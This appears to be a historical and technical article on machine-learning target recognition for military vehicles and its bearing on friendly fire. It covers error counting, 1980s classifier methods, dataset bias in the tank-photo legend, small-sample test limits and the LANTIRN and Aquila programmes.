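# Machine learning for military target identification: the aim of reducing friendly fire and the record of reliability since the 1980s

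## Friendly fire, target recognition and how identification errors are counted

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and names military objects, such as tanks, ships and aircraft, in sensor data without a person's help. The data may come from a television camera, a thermal imager (which forms a picture from heat) or a radar. Aided target recognition uses the same software to mark possible targets on a display, and a person decides what they are. Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997) reviewed ten years of US Army work on both in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs From Image Forming*. Their most sophisticated example of ATR was a missile that finds, chooses and follows its own target after launch.

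Machine learning in this field covers any classifier whose rules engineers fit to examples instead of writing them by hand. This includes today's deep neural networks and the statistical methods of the early 1980s, such as k-nearest neighbour, which gives an object the most common label among the stored examples most similar to it.

Armed forces have wanted machine learning software for target identification partly to reduce the number of soldiers killed by friendly fire. Whether it can do so depends on what causes those deaths and which mistakes the software makes.

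### How friendly fire happens

Friendly fire, which the military calls fratricide, means casualties from the weapons of one's own or an allied force. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, counted every case in which friendly personnel came under fire from friendly weapons, except purely mechanical failures. The US Army's training command used a narrower definition, which required the shooter to believe he was engaging the enemy. The choice of definition makes only a limited difference, because few incidents come from faulty equipment alone.

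The most obvious cause of friendly fire is misidentification, in which the shooter mistakes a friend for an enemy. One night in October 1942, for example, the American destroyer Duncan left its group and charged a Japanese fleet. American cruiser crews saw its gun flashes close to known Japanese ships, assumed it was Japanese too, and shelled it.

Other friendly fire deaths come from errors in location. In the Second World War, artillery fire was often misplaced because a forward observer described the target correctly relative to himself but gave the gun crews the wrong map position. Nobody had mistaken a friend for an enemy, and the gun crews could not see the target.

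Poor coordination between neighbouring units also causes friendly fire. On Guam in August 1944, two battalions of the same American division fired a few mortar rounds to adjust their weapons for the night. Each mistook the other's rounds for Japanese fire and shot back, and tanks joined in. The mistake was discovered partly because each battalion asked the same artillery unit to shell the other.

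The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced a US Army breakdown of the causes of 58 friendly fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. All involved direct fire, in which the shooter aims at something he can see. Poor coordination accounted for 45 percent, misidentification for 26 percent and inexperience for 19 percent, with the rest unknown. These shares cover only part of the problem, because *Fratricide Prevention*, an appendix to a US Army field manual, attributes almost 75 percent of incidents in earlier twentieth-century wars to supporting fire from aircraft and artillery.

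The categories overlap, since most incidents involve a series of mistakes. A lost gunner may aim at friendly troops, but he will not fire unless he also fails to recognise them. Better recognition could therefore prevent some incidents that began with a navigation error, but not those in which an artillery crew has the wrong coordinates.

Good coordination can also hide poor identification. Early in the Second World War the German army marked its infantry positions with coloured panels and later drew safety lines for its pilots. Both methods worked while the front was static. Once the tanks broke through, attacks by German aircraft on German troops rose sharply, although the pilots had become no worse at recognising tanks.

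### Cooperative and non-cooperative identification

Combat identification is everything a force does to tell friend, foe and neutral apart before firing. In cooperative identification, the friendly object helps to identify itself. Painted insignia are a simple example, and the main electronic method is a coded radio query and reply known as identification friend or foe (IFF).

The Mark XII was the standard IFF system on US aircraft and ships when the Office of Technology Assessment described it in 1993. An interrogator, with its antenna pointing along a radar beam, sends radio pulses at 1.03 gigahertz towards an unknown aircraft. A transponder on that aircraft replies at 1.09 gigahertz, and the reply appears on the operator's radar screen. In the ordinary modes, the gap between two query pulses determines what information the transponder sends back. The secure mode of that period, Mode 4,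 used an encrypted query, and the transponder ignored any query that lacked the right code. This was meant to stop an enemy from locating the aircraft by triggering its transponder.

Cooperative systems sort contacts into "friend" and "unknown", because a valid reply is strong evidence of a friend but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy. A silent aircraft may be neutral, may belong to an ally without the equipment, or may have a transponder that is broken or switched off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they switched off their transponders when they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that a query would give them away.

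Whether forces fire on an unidentified contact depends on the rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when to fire, which reflect the harm each possible mistake could do. An enemy mistaken for a friend could cripple an aircraft carrier, so the US Navy's wartime rule was to treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it could prove otherwise. Fighters defending a wide area had other defences behind them, so they could let an unidentified aircraft pass and needed positive evidence that it was an enemy before shooting. Tank crews are in a situation more like the carrier's, because the tank that fires first usually wins and their own lives are at risk.

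Non-cooperative identification, which includes ATR, identifies an object from its appearance, radar echo, sound or emissions, without needing a reply from it. Unlike a query system, it can supply positive evidence that an object is an enemy. It also brings some benefit when only a few vehicles carry it, whereas a query system is of little use until nearly every friendly vehicle in the area has a transponder. However, it requires a large library of signatures covering each type of object from every angle and in many configurations, and an enemy can try to defeat it by changing how their equipment looks.

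Radar waves reflecting from the spinning blades inside a jet engine shift in frequency in a pattern characteristic of the engine. This signature identifies the engine rather than the aircraft, so it cannot distinguish between aircraft that use the same engine, such as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport.

### Four levels of discrimination

Military engineers divide the task of naming an object into four levels of increasing difficulty. Detection means finding that something of military interest is present. For ground targets, classification means telling whether the object is tracked or wheeled, recognition means telling whether it is a tank or a truck, and identification means telling whether it is, for example, an American M1 tank or a Soviet-designed T-72.

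The usual measure of how much detail each level demands comes from John Johnson of the US Army's night-vision laboratory. In 1958 he had observers look at military targets through viewing devices. *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited* (Leachtenauer, 2003) describes the procedure. Johnson moved a target away until observers could only just identify, recognise or detect it. He then put a pattern of bars in the same view and made the bars finer until observers could only just separate them. The number of line pairs (one dark bar and one light) that would fit across the target's smallest dimension gave the resolution the task required.

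The rule of thumb from this work is one line pair for detection, four for recognition and eight for identification. Johnson's own figure for identification was lower, at 6.4 plus or minus 1.5, according to *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015). The Army laboratory later used eight as one of the values in its performance model, according to *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001). All of these numbers refer to a 50 percent chance of success.

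The arithmetic is simple. If a sight can resolve *f* line pairs per milliradian (a small unit of angle), and the target is *H* metres high at a range of *R* kilometres, the number of line pairs across it is

N = f × H / R

In clear air, an observer using a sight that resolves five line pairs per milliradian has a 50 percent chance of detecting a vehicle 2.4 metres high at 12 kilometres, of recognising it as a tank at 3 kilometres, and of identifying the model at 1.5 kilometres. Haze would shorten these ranges. A 50 percent chance of correct identification is a poor basis for opening fire. By the formula that Leachtenauer gives for other success rates, a 90 percent chance requires 1.75 times as many line pairs on the vehicle, which reduces the identification range to about 860 metres. Between 3 kilometres and 860 metres, a gunner may well know that he is looking at a tank but be unsure which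 model it is.

These figures are rough averages over people, targets and scenes. Sjaardema and colleagues collected later experiments in which the viewing angle, the background and the individual observer all changed the result. The Army experiments behind the performance model also had extremely few false alarms, because the experimenters deliberately told observers to respond only when very confident. A frightened tank crew may not be so cautious. In *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004) called the criteria "fundamentally flawed" for many modern imagers, because they depend only on the finest pattern an observer can resolve and ignore how well the device shows coarser detail. The Army laboratory replaced them with the targeting task performance metric, as *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance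 Metric* explains. The old rule still helps explain why identification is so much harder than detection.

### How testers count errors

To assess detection, testers need both the detection probability, which is the share of real targets that the system finds, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often it reports a target where there is none. Army testers count false alarms per square degree of the scene. A square degree covers about one square metre at 60 metres. Many false alarms come from clutter, meaning objects such as trees or rocks that may look like targets.

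The detection and false alarm figures mean little unless they are read together. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) describes how tests produce them. The software gives each possible target it marks a confidence score. Testers compare each mark with a record of where the real targets were, and count it as a detection if it is close enough to one and as a false alarm if not. Then, working from the most confident mark to the least, they plot the share of targets found so far against the false alarms so far. This produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which lies higher and further to the left for a better system.

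A hypothetical example shows why the curve is useful. In a test with 20 real targets spread over 100 square degrees, a program with a strict confidence threshold finds 10 targets and raises 2 false alarms. With a loose threshold, the same program finds 18 and raises 30, so its detection probability rises from 50 to 90 percent. If a tank commander used it to search a strip 60 degrees wide and 5 degrees high, or 300 square degrees, the same rates would produce about 6 false alarms with the strict threshold and 90 with the loose one. Ratches writes that operators may switch off a system that raises too many false alarms, and that firing at a false target is also dangerous because it reveals the shooter's position.

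A ROC curve also applies to only one set of test pictures, and may change if the background, the weather or the condition of the targets changes. It does not measure friendly fire. If the testers' list of targets includes tanks in general, marking a friendly tank counts as a correct detection.

For the higher levels, testers use a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the system gave each possible label to each true type of object. This invented example is for a classifier shown 100 pictures each of two friendly vehicles, the M1 tank and the M2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, and one enemy vehicle, the T-72 tank.

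| True vehicle | Labelled M1 | Labelled M2 | Labelled T-72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (friend) | 84 | 2 | 14 |
| M2 (friend) | 3 | 96 | 1 |
| T-72 (enemy) | 9 | 1 | 90 |

The classifier labels 270 of 300 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 90 percent. Of its 30 errors, 5 confuse one friendly vehicle with another and would not change a decision to fire. Another 10 label an enemy as a friend, which may get the crew killed. The remaining 15 label a friend as an enemy, and 14 of those involve the M1, so about one M1 in seven is mislabeled as an enemy. A classifier whose 30 errors all confused the M1 with the M2, both friendly, would have the same accuracy but would never label a friend as an enemy. The table also does not show the risk in battle, where the share of "T-72" labels wrongly given to friendly vehicles rises with the share of friendly vehicles in view.

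How reliable an identification device must be also depends on what other checks are made before someone fires. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that 90 percent reliability would be adequate if the device added a final check to human eyes and common sense, but disastrous if it replaced them. Calling it adequate in the first case assumes that people with the device still check as carefully as they did before, an assumption that experiments have since tested.

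The same study gives an example with two devices, each of which wrongly classes 10 percent of friends as hostile. If the shooter fires only when both class a target as hostile, 1 percent of friends are still misidentified, provided that the devices fail independently. They may not, because battle damage can change a vehicle's appearance and knock out its transponder at the same time.

### Vehicle type and allegiance

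In target recognition, "identification" means determining the model of a vehicle or aircraft, while in combat identification it means establishing which side the object is on. During the Cold War, the model more or less indicated the side, since NATO forces had NATO weapons and Warsaw Pact forces had Warsaw Pact weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Syrian troops on the American side had the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqi enemy, and Iraq flew some of the same French-made aircraft as France. Even if a classifier had correctly labelled the model of every one of those tanks, a gunner would still not have known which were friendly.

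Mistaking a target's type does not always mean mistaking its allegiance. Leachtenauer describes an experiment in which 15 observers tried to name six kinds of fighter from televised photographs of models. In front views, observers most often confused the A-4 and the F-4, both American designs, a confusion that accounted for 44 percent of the errors. In side views, 27 percent of the errors were confusions between the American F-14 and the Soviet MiG-21.

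Closer inspection can sometimes show which of two forces owns a weapon that both use. One air force may fit different engines, carry different missiles or use different radar frequencies from another, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected non-cooperative methods to exploit such differences. They are much subtler than the difference between a tank and a truck, and many are not visible in an image. Soldiers have always compensated by considering where the vehicle is, which way it is heading and whether anyone has reported friendly forces in the area. That information is subject to the same navigation and coordination errors that cause so much friendly fire.

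## 1958 to 1990: how machines were trained to recognise military targets

### The first attempts with aerial photographs

In the 1950s and 1960s, military photo interpreters searched large volumes of aerial photographs by eye for tanks, aircraft and installations. Engineers hoped a machine could do part of this work. One of the first they tried was the perceptron, a simple classifier that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958.

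A perceptron learns from labelled examples. Light-sensitive cells turn a picture into electrical signals, and randomly wired units combine them. The machine multiplies each unit's output by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the picture as a target if the total exceeds a threshold. After an error, a training rule adjusts the weights to move that picture's total towards the correct side of the threshold. In experiments published in 1961, a small laboratory perceptron learned from a few examples to identify letters, geometric figures and simplified images from aerial photographs. These were compact objects with clear outlines, unlike a tank partly hidden by trees.

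The US armed forces paid for some of this research. The CIA's declassified *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* records that the Air Force was supporting one project while the Navy could no longer afford another.

Engineers at the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania took a more statistical approach. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) described a two-level procedure for detecting complex targets in aerial photographs. At the first level, small classifiers each examined one patch of the photograph and made a partial decision about it. The second level combined these decisions into a final answer. The engineers calculated the weights from the statistics of sample pictures, some with targets and some without, instead of correcting them after each mistake as Rosenblatt had done.

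The online essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces a 1991 foreword in which Laveen Kanal recalled the project. The method recognised tanks so well that the Army classified the final reports, and the team could not publish its results. The money promised for the next stage then went to a group working on optical filters.

### The network that learned the weather

The Philco project may also lie behind the best-known story about target recognition, in which a neural network learns to recognise the weather instead of tanks. Fraser (1998) told a typical version in *Neural Network Follies*. In his version, Pentagon researchers in the 1980s took 100 photographs of tanks hiding behind trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of each group and locked the rest away. The network sorted the unseen half perfectly, but on a new set of photographs its answers were random.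 Someone eventually noticed that the researchers had photographed the tanks on a cloudy day and the empty woods on a sunny one.

There is no good evidence that the tank experiment happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions of the story, which differ in almost every detail. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who published one of the earliest in 1992, set it in the early days of the perceptron and put the tanks in sunshine. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, blamed a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. In other versions, the network has to tell American tanks from Soviet ones, or the failure happens during the 1991 Gulf War. None can be traced to a report of the original experiment. Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, adds that even the earliest written versions describe the story as a legend or possibly apocryphal, and that nobody from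 such a project has come forward to confirm it.

The nearest thing to a first-hand account comes from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he described a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where a speaker explained how to train a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. He recalled objecting from the audience that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he did not mention any test that confirmed this.

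*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that the speaker was presenting the Philco work, and that people who repeated Fredkin's objection gradually came to report it as fact. The link to Philco is uncertain, since "random net" describes a perceptron better than a system with calculated weights. The Philco system was also unlikely to have this fault, because its engineers had studied a filter that replaces the brightness of each pixel with how much it differs from its neighbours. Brightening the whole picture evenly doesn't change those differences.

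The fault in the story is nevertheless real, and researchers call it dataset bias. It arises when something irrelevant, such as the weather, differs consistently between the groups of training pictures, so that a classifier can separate the groups without recognising the objects. Revealing it requires test pictures from another place, day or camera, because if half the original pictures are held back for a test, both halves contain the same difference.

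Measured failures of this kind are usually less dramatic than the one in the tank story. Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to recognise cars in one public collection of photographs and tested it on cars from another. Its accuracy fell from 57 to 36 percent. In another case, a classifier recognised horses partly by the copyright watermarks on the photographs. Modern training methods often deliberately vary the brightness of pictures, which makes the exact failure in the tank story less likely.

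Dataset bias could be particularly dangerous when a classifier had to tell friend from foe. An army can photograph its own tanks at its own training grounds, but may have to get pictures of enemy tanks from other sources. A classifier could then separate the two sides perfectly in a test by recognising the landscape or the camera, but fail once both sides were on the same battlefield.

### The processing chain of the 1980s

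By the 1980s, most researchers in the field worked with images from forward-looking infrared cameras, in which objects hotter than their surroundings appear bright. Bhanu surveyed their methods in *Automatic Target Recognition* (1986) and described the steps a typical system followed: removing noise from the image, detecting, outlining, measuring and classifying objects, then prioritising and tracking them.

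Noise removal often used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. For example, nine neighbouring pixels might have the values 20, 20, 20, 21, 21, 21, 22, 22 and 250, the last caused by a sensor fault. Averaging them would give about 46 and leave a bright smudge, but the median is 21, so the fault disappears. A median filter also keeps edges sharp, which matters because later steps depend on the target's outline.

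To detect targets, many systems moved a double window across the image. The inner window was about the size of a target, and the outer one took in the background around it. If the inner window had an average brightness of 140 and the surrounding area an average of 100, the contrast of 40 might be enough to mark the spot as a possible target. The windows had to match the size of the target in the image, which depends on its distance. An infrared camera does not measure distance directly. A laser or radar can, but it sends out a signal that the enemy may detect.

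If the detector misses a target, none of the later steps can process it. Bhanu gives an example in which the double window marked several possible targets but missed a moving one near the top of the picture. A program that compared successive frames found it by its motion.

The next step, segmentation, separated the target from its background. The simplest method was to choose a brightness threshold and keep everything above it. In *Object Detection in Infrared Images*, Milgram and Rosenfeld assumed that a target is an evenly hot region surrounded by an evenly cooler area. A count of the pixels at each brightness should then show two peaks, and the threshold can go between them.

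In a thermal image, a single brightness threshold often cuts off part of a vehicle, because the engine may be hot while the rest of the hull is colder than the ground. Some systems tried several thresholds and kept the one whose outline best matched the edges in the image. Others used relaxation, a method that gives each pixel a provisional label and repeatedly revises it to agree better with the labels of its neighbours.

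The system used the outline to calculate features, which are numbers that describe the object. They included its shape and brightness, and a set of measures called Hu's moments, which summarise how the object's area is distributed. In theory, these moments stay the same when the object moves, turns or changes size in the picture, but they change somewhat when the object covers only a few pixels, and they also vary with contrast.

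A classifier then used the features to choose a label, usually a type of vehicle such as a tank or a truck. The system ranked the labelled targets by a stored order of importance and by how likely each label was to be right, and passed them to a tracker. If a target went behind an obstacle, one kind of tracker "coasted", using what it had recorded before losing the target to find it again. This worked only if the target kept the same speed and direction while out of sight. Tracking could also improve classification, since the system could wait until several frames produced the same label.

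Developers had reported good classification, but on very small sets of images that included no attempts by an enemy to deceive the system. Bhanu wrote that in practice the systems had been only partly successful and had produced many false alarms. He attributed this to clutter shaped like real targets, vehicles whose appearance changed from one occasion to the next, and targets partly hidden from view. He also noted that the systems made little use of a target's surroundings, such as roads.

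### Nearest neighbours and a half-hidden tank

Most of the classifiers in the survey used the k-nearest-neighbour method, which gives an object the most common label among the *k* stored examples most similar to it.

An invented example with two features shows how this works. The first is the length of the object's outline divided by its height. The second is the share of the smallest enclosing rectangle that the object fills. A tank seen from the side has a long hull and a shorter turret, so it leaves the upper corners of the rectangle empty. A truck with a tall cargo box fills most of its rectangle.

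Suppose that the hull of a new tank is 30 pixels long and 6 high in the image, and the turret on top is 12 pixels long and 6 high. Leaving out the gun, the whole tank is 30 pixels long and 12 high, a ratio of 2.5. It covers 252 of the 360 pixels in its rectangle, or 0.70. The system measures the distance *d* between this tank and each stored vehicle from the differences in the two features:

d = √[(difference in ratio)² + (difference in share filled)²]

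If the tank drives behind a bank of earth that hides its lower half, only the turret is visible. The turret is 12 pixels long and 6 high, so the ratio of length to height falls to 2.0. It fills its whole rectangle, so the share filled rises to 1.00.

| Stored vehicle | Length ÷ height | Share filled | Distance from the whole tank | Distance from the half-hidden tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank A | 2.6 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
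| Tank B | 2.4 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Tank C | 2.5 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Truck A | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Truck B | 1.9 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Truck C | 2.2 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

With *k* set to 3, the nearest neighbours of the fully visible tank are all tanks, and those of the half-hidden tank are all trucks. Both votes are unanimous, so they give no sign that the second label is wrong. This is a serious weakness on a battlefield, because tank crews deliberately take up positions behind banks of earth.

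A designer could set the system to output "unknown" whenever the nearest stored vehicle is too far away. A limit of 0.12 would reject the half-hidden tank, whose nearest neighbour is 0.14 away. But it would also reject some real trucks. If truck B were new instead of stored, its nearest neighbour would be truck A, 0.20 away.

Storing half-hidden tanks as examples would not solve the problem either, because their two numbers would lie among those of the trucks. The system would need other features and many more pictures. Bhanu recommended 10 to 200 samples for each combination of vehicle type, viewing angle and scenario. With five types, eight angles and ten scenarios, that is 4,000 to 80,000 pictures. One comparison of outlining methods in the survey had used 51 pictures.

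A Bayesian classifier also takes into account how common each type of vehicle is expected to be. It multiplies this prior probability by the probability of seeing these features on that type. Suppose that 2 percent of tank views and 10 percent of truck views look like the half-hidden tank. If tanks and trucks are equally common, the probability that the object is a truck is 10 / (10 + 2), or 83 percent. If nine vehicles in ten are tanks, the probability that it is a tank is (0.9 × 2) / (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10), or 64 percent, so the classifier labels the same picture a tank instead of a truck.

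This correction is only as accurate as the expectation it relies on. If a commander believes that only enemy vehicles are in an area, a classifier that uses this belief as its prior will tend to label a lost friendly vehicle as an enemy. The same mistaken belief could lead a gunner to fire without a classifier, so a Bayesian classifier might repeat the human error instead of preventing it.

Designers often assumed that the features of each type followed a bell curve, so that they could estimate the probability of each set of features. Linear classifiers assumed that the curves had the same spread for every type, which made the boundary between two types a straight line, while quadratic classifiers allowed the spreads to differ, which usually made the boundary curved. Bhanu warned that the real data might not follow bell curves.

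### Templates and written rules

Template matching doesn't require choosing features. The system stores a reference picture of each vehicle, lays each picture over the new image and calculates how closely the pixels match. It then labels the image with the name of the vehicle that matches best.

Template matching is difficult because it needs so many templates. Ten vehicles seen from 72 directions, at five camera angles and in ten sizes, would need 36,000, before allowing for turned turrets, open hatches or cold engines. Roth, in *Neural Networks for Automatic Target Recognition* (1990), judged it impractical to compare an image with templates of every possible target and all its variations. Small differences in viewpoint can also spoil a match. Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a template classifier for radar images and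 got surprisingly poor results for some targets, because the radar's viewing geometry differed between the new image and the best template. They corrected this by generating references from a model.

Knowledge-based systems added written rules about where targets are likely to be and how different kinds of evidence fit together. In one design, separate programs looked for regions, edges and textures and posted their findings in a shared store called a blackboard. Other programs used those findings to propose a target type and test it against the image. Bhanu shows a picture in which a detector marked many objects, and the rule that targets would be "along the road side" picked out the three real ones.

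A rule that expects targets to be on roads helps only while the enemy keeps to them. Bhanu thought that rule-based systems suited a specific operation and region, and wanted to know how they would perform near the limits of what their rules covered. Most of the work was only a few years old and had produced few results. Writing the rules was also slow, since engineers had to describe each target and environment by hand.

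### Neural networks return

Researchers went back to neural networks in the late 1980s partly because they hoped to avoid that labour. The perceptron had only one layer of trained weights, and in the early 1960s nobody had a reliable way to train several layers. Backpropagation, which became popular in the 1980s, solved this problem by calculating how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error and adjusting each one to reduce the error.

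Roth, a physicist at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, argued that a network could learn from examples what engineers would otherwise have to write as rules, and that further training could adapt it to new targets. A network could also combine very different features, such as an object's size and whether it had hot spots, even when they had no obvious common scale. Engineers could then examine the weights to see whether a feature had made any difference, and remove it if it had not.

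Roth's evidence was mostly preliminary. In simulations, a network for finding weak targets in heavy clutter improved the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 12 decibels, or about 16 times. This gain was in detection and does not show that a network could identify what it had found. Roth still listed high false-alarm rates and partly hidden targets among the main problems, and wrote that target recognition needed substantial development before operational use.

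At Lincoln Laboratory, another group built networks that learned to recognise an object from a series of views. Waxman, Seibert and colleagues modelled their system partly on how monkeys recognise faces (*Neural Systems for Automatic Target Learning and Recognition*, 1993). To recognise an aircraft, the system first found the sharp corners of its silhouette. It then rearranged them so that the aircraft's size or tilt in the picture did not affect the pattern, and reduced the result to a small grid of numbers.

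A network called ART-2 sorted these grids into categories of similar views without human labels. It compared each new view with its stored patterns. If the closest match exceeded a set limit, called the vigilance, the view joined that category; otherwise, it started a new one. The team gave the network 1,488 views of three model aircraft: an F-16 fighter, an F-18 fighter and the Spruce Goose, a giant transport. It formed 41 categories, many of which contained views of more than one aircraft, so a single silhouette was often not enough to tell them apart.

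To deal with this, Waxman and colleagues added a second network that learned which views follow one another as an aircraft turns. Two views may each fit both fighters, while the change from the first view to the second fits only one aircraft. In a test on a sequence of 50 F-16 images, the system at first answered "other", then changed to F-16 as the evidence accumulated and kept that answer. A soldier who has to decide within seconds may not have time to watch a target turn.

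The team adapted the system to radar images of three ground vehicles, training it on about 3,000 views of each. They made the images by turning each vehicle on a turntable in front of a fixed radar. In one test, the system correctly identified the first vehicle in all 45 new views, although it also gave the third vehicle high scores. But the training set included views from every even-numbered angle around the vehicle, and the test views came from odd-numbered angles, so each was only a degree away from views used in training. The team acknowledged that the test images were "not very different from the training data", and said that many studies of target recognition lacked adequate data.

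### No errors in 22 images

A third group at Lincoln Laboratory reported a perfect score on pictures of real vehicles in natural scenery. *Neural Network Architectures for General Image Recognition* (Harvey, DiCaprio and Heinemann, 1992) describes their work between February 1989 and January 1990 to build a general vision system that could learn very different kinds of object. They tested it on military vehicles and on cells from cervical smears.

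The military set consisted of 40 television images: 20 of the M48A5 tank, 16 of the M110 self-propelled howitzer and 4 of the M113 armoured personnel carrier. All the vehicles were 700 metres away, against trees and rolling hills, and faced in various directions. The system measured the object's size, general shape and interior edges, and passed these features to an ART-2 network. The team trained it on 10 tank images and 8 howitzer images, then tested it on the other 22 images, on which it made no errors.

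The test was easier than that result suggests. Someone had centred a small window on each vehicle by hand, so the system never had to find a target or reject a false one. Harvey and colleagues therefore called their score an upper limit on what the complete system could do. All the vehicles were also at the same distance, which is seldom true in battle.

The system could not have named the four personnel carriers, because the training set contained none. The team counted them as correct because the system placed them in an unknown category. That is a useful answer and much safer than calling a friendly carrier an enemy tank, but it depended on the vigilance setting, which the team had changed from 0.999 in training to 0.997 for this result. Four images are too few to show that the new setting would reliably separate unfamiliar vehicles from familiar ones.

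The perfect score on the cells had weaknesses too. The team had made the 156 images by rotating pictures of only 39 cells, so images of the same cell could appear in both training and testing. When randomly chosen training images gave high error rates, the team started again with four images and repeatedly added some of those that the system had misclassified. The images left for testing were therefore partly ones that the system already classified correctly.

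Even if the vehicle test had been free of such problems, 22 images could show only a limited amount. If the system's true error rate is *p*, and each image is an independent trial, the probability of making no errors in 22 images is

(1 − p)²²

This probability falls to 5 percent when *p* is 0.127. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the test therefore cannot rule out an error rate of up to roughly one vehicle in eight.

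The uncertainty is greater for each type of vehicle taken separately, which matters because friendly fire depends on which mistakes are made. Identifying all ten tanks correctly is consistent with an error rate of up to 26 percent for tanks, and identifying all four personnel carriers correctly is consistent with one of up to 53 percent. These limits apply only to images like those in the test, not to vehicles at other distances, behind smoke or half hidden by a bank.

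Harvey and colleagues called their results preliminary and wrote that measuring error rates below a few percent would take "massive testing". By the same formula, they would have needed 59 images without a mistake to show that the error rate was below 5 percent, and 299 to show that it was below 1 percent.

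## The 1980s: what target recognition was for, and where friendly fire came in

### Faster attacks with fewer people at risk

The armed forces that paid for target recognition in the 1980s mainly wanted to find and attack enemy vehicles faster. Bhanu opened his 1986 survey by saying that a target recognition system "effectively removes man from the process of target acquisition and recognition". He wanted this because a system that depends on a person is generally slow, unreliable and vulnerable. He also thought such systems would be important for helping pilots who fly fast and low at night or in bad weather. Bhanu does not mention friendly fire in his introduction, though "unreliable" might cover a gunner who fires at his own side.

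Ratches later recalled that the US Army feared massed Soviet armour would come through the Fulda Gap, a stretch of low ground near the border between East and West Germany, and expected tanks to fight tanks. In his view, automatic recognition is valuable mainly because it shortens the time a crew needs to find and engage a target. The crew can then destroy more enemy vehicles and is more likely to survive.

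According to Ratches, the classic task in this battle was to detect and recognise a target in enough detail to fire at it. Recognition only means telling a tank from a truck, so a system could have done this task correctly and still marked a friendly tank as a target.

This mattered less when the targets were far behind the enemy's front. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, notes that people who interpret reconnaissance photographs assume that vehicles parked deep inside an enemy country belong to the enemy. They want to know whether an object is a vehicle, then whether it is a tank, then what type of tank. A soldier at the front may care much more about whose vehicle it is than whether it is a truck or a tank. Two of the best-known programmes that Bhanu linked to target recognition, LANTIRN and Aquila, were largely for attacking targets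 beyond the front.

### LANTIRN

LANTIRN (Low-Altitude Navigation and Targeting Infrared for Night) was a pair of pods that the US Air Force hung under its attack aircraft. *Air Force Procurement*, a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, explains why the Air Force bought it. In 1982 only about 70 of its aircraft could attack ground targets at night and in bad weather. The Air Force said it needed 700 to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger numbers.

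The navigation pod had an infrared camera and a radar that let the pilot follow the terrain at low altitude. The targeting pod had a second infrared camera, with wide and narrow views, and a laser for guiding bombs. Its designers wanted it to pick out objects as small as tanks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming On and Coming Up* (1985). They reasoned that a pod that could find a tank would easily find bridges, missile sites or command centres.

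It is hard for one person to fly very low in the dark while finding a tank on a small screen. Auditors warned of this in GAO's *The Air Force LANTIRN Program Must Surmount Some Formidable Difficulties* (1982). They found that the program's expected cost had more than tripled, and doubted that pilots could fly as low as the Air Force had assumed without an excessive workload. Software that marked likely tanks on the screen would obviously have helped.

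LANTIRN's targeting pod did not yet have automatic target recognition, although Bhanu listed LANTIRN among the systems that incorporated it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fighting Around the Clock* (1987) reported that the pod had the space and electrical fittings for a recognition system "yet to be incorporated".

The pod did have an automatic tracker. Once the pilot had chosen an object, the tracker kept the camera and laser pointed at it. Another device compared the pod's infrared picture with the picture from a Maverick missile's camera, so that the missile would lock on to the same object. Both devices worked without identifying the object, so the tracker would have followed a friendly tank as steadily as an enemy one.

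Even without recognition software, the targeting pod was hard to build. Early versions leaked, and their wires and connectors broke. After engineers repackaged the pod, it still could not be used to attack small targets from the required distance, and they had to rework all of its optics. Recognition software would have depended on the same optics for its images.

Target recognition remained optional for years afterwards. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet on LANTIRN lists software for tracking targets, but none for recognising them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described a later proposal for an unfunded upgrade that included an "automatic target cuer" to help the crew detect and identify targets. Paul Lewis reported for FlightGlobal that the Air Force left automatic combat identification out of the basic requirement when it asked companies to bid for a successor to the pod.

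### The Aquila drone

The US Army wanted Aquila, a small remotely piloted aircraft, to find artillery targets. GAO's *Army's Remotely Piloted Vehicle Shows Good Potential but Faces a Lengthy Development* (1982) describes it as meant to reach areas beyond the front that ground observers could not see and where piloted aircraft faced high risk. Bhanu raised the same concern about vulnerable people.

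The Army did plan to add recognition software. Jon Desmond of its night-vision laboratory described the plan in an abstract in the American Defense Preparedness Association's *Proceedings of the Avionics Section, Air Armament Division* (1981). He listed "target cuers" among the future improvements because they would improve tracking and reduce the data the drone had to transmit by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

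The saving comes from sending only the parts of the picture that seem to contain targets. If a picture has 250,000 pixels, a thousandfold reduction leaves one patch of about 16 by 16 pixels. At that rate the operator could still reject a false alarm, but would never see a target the software had missed. He would also not see most of the surroundings, which might have shown that a vehicle was friendly.

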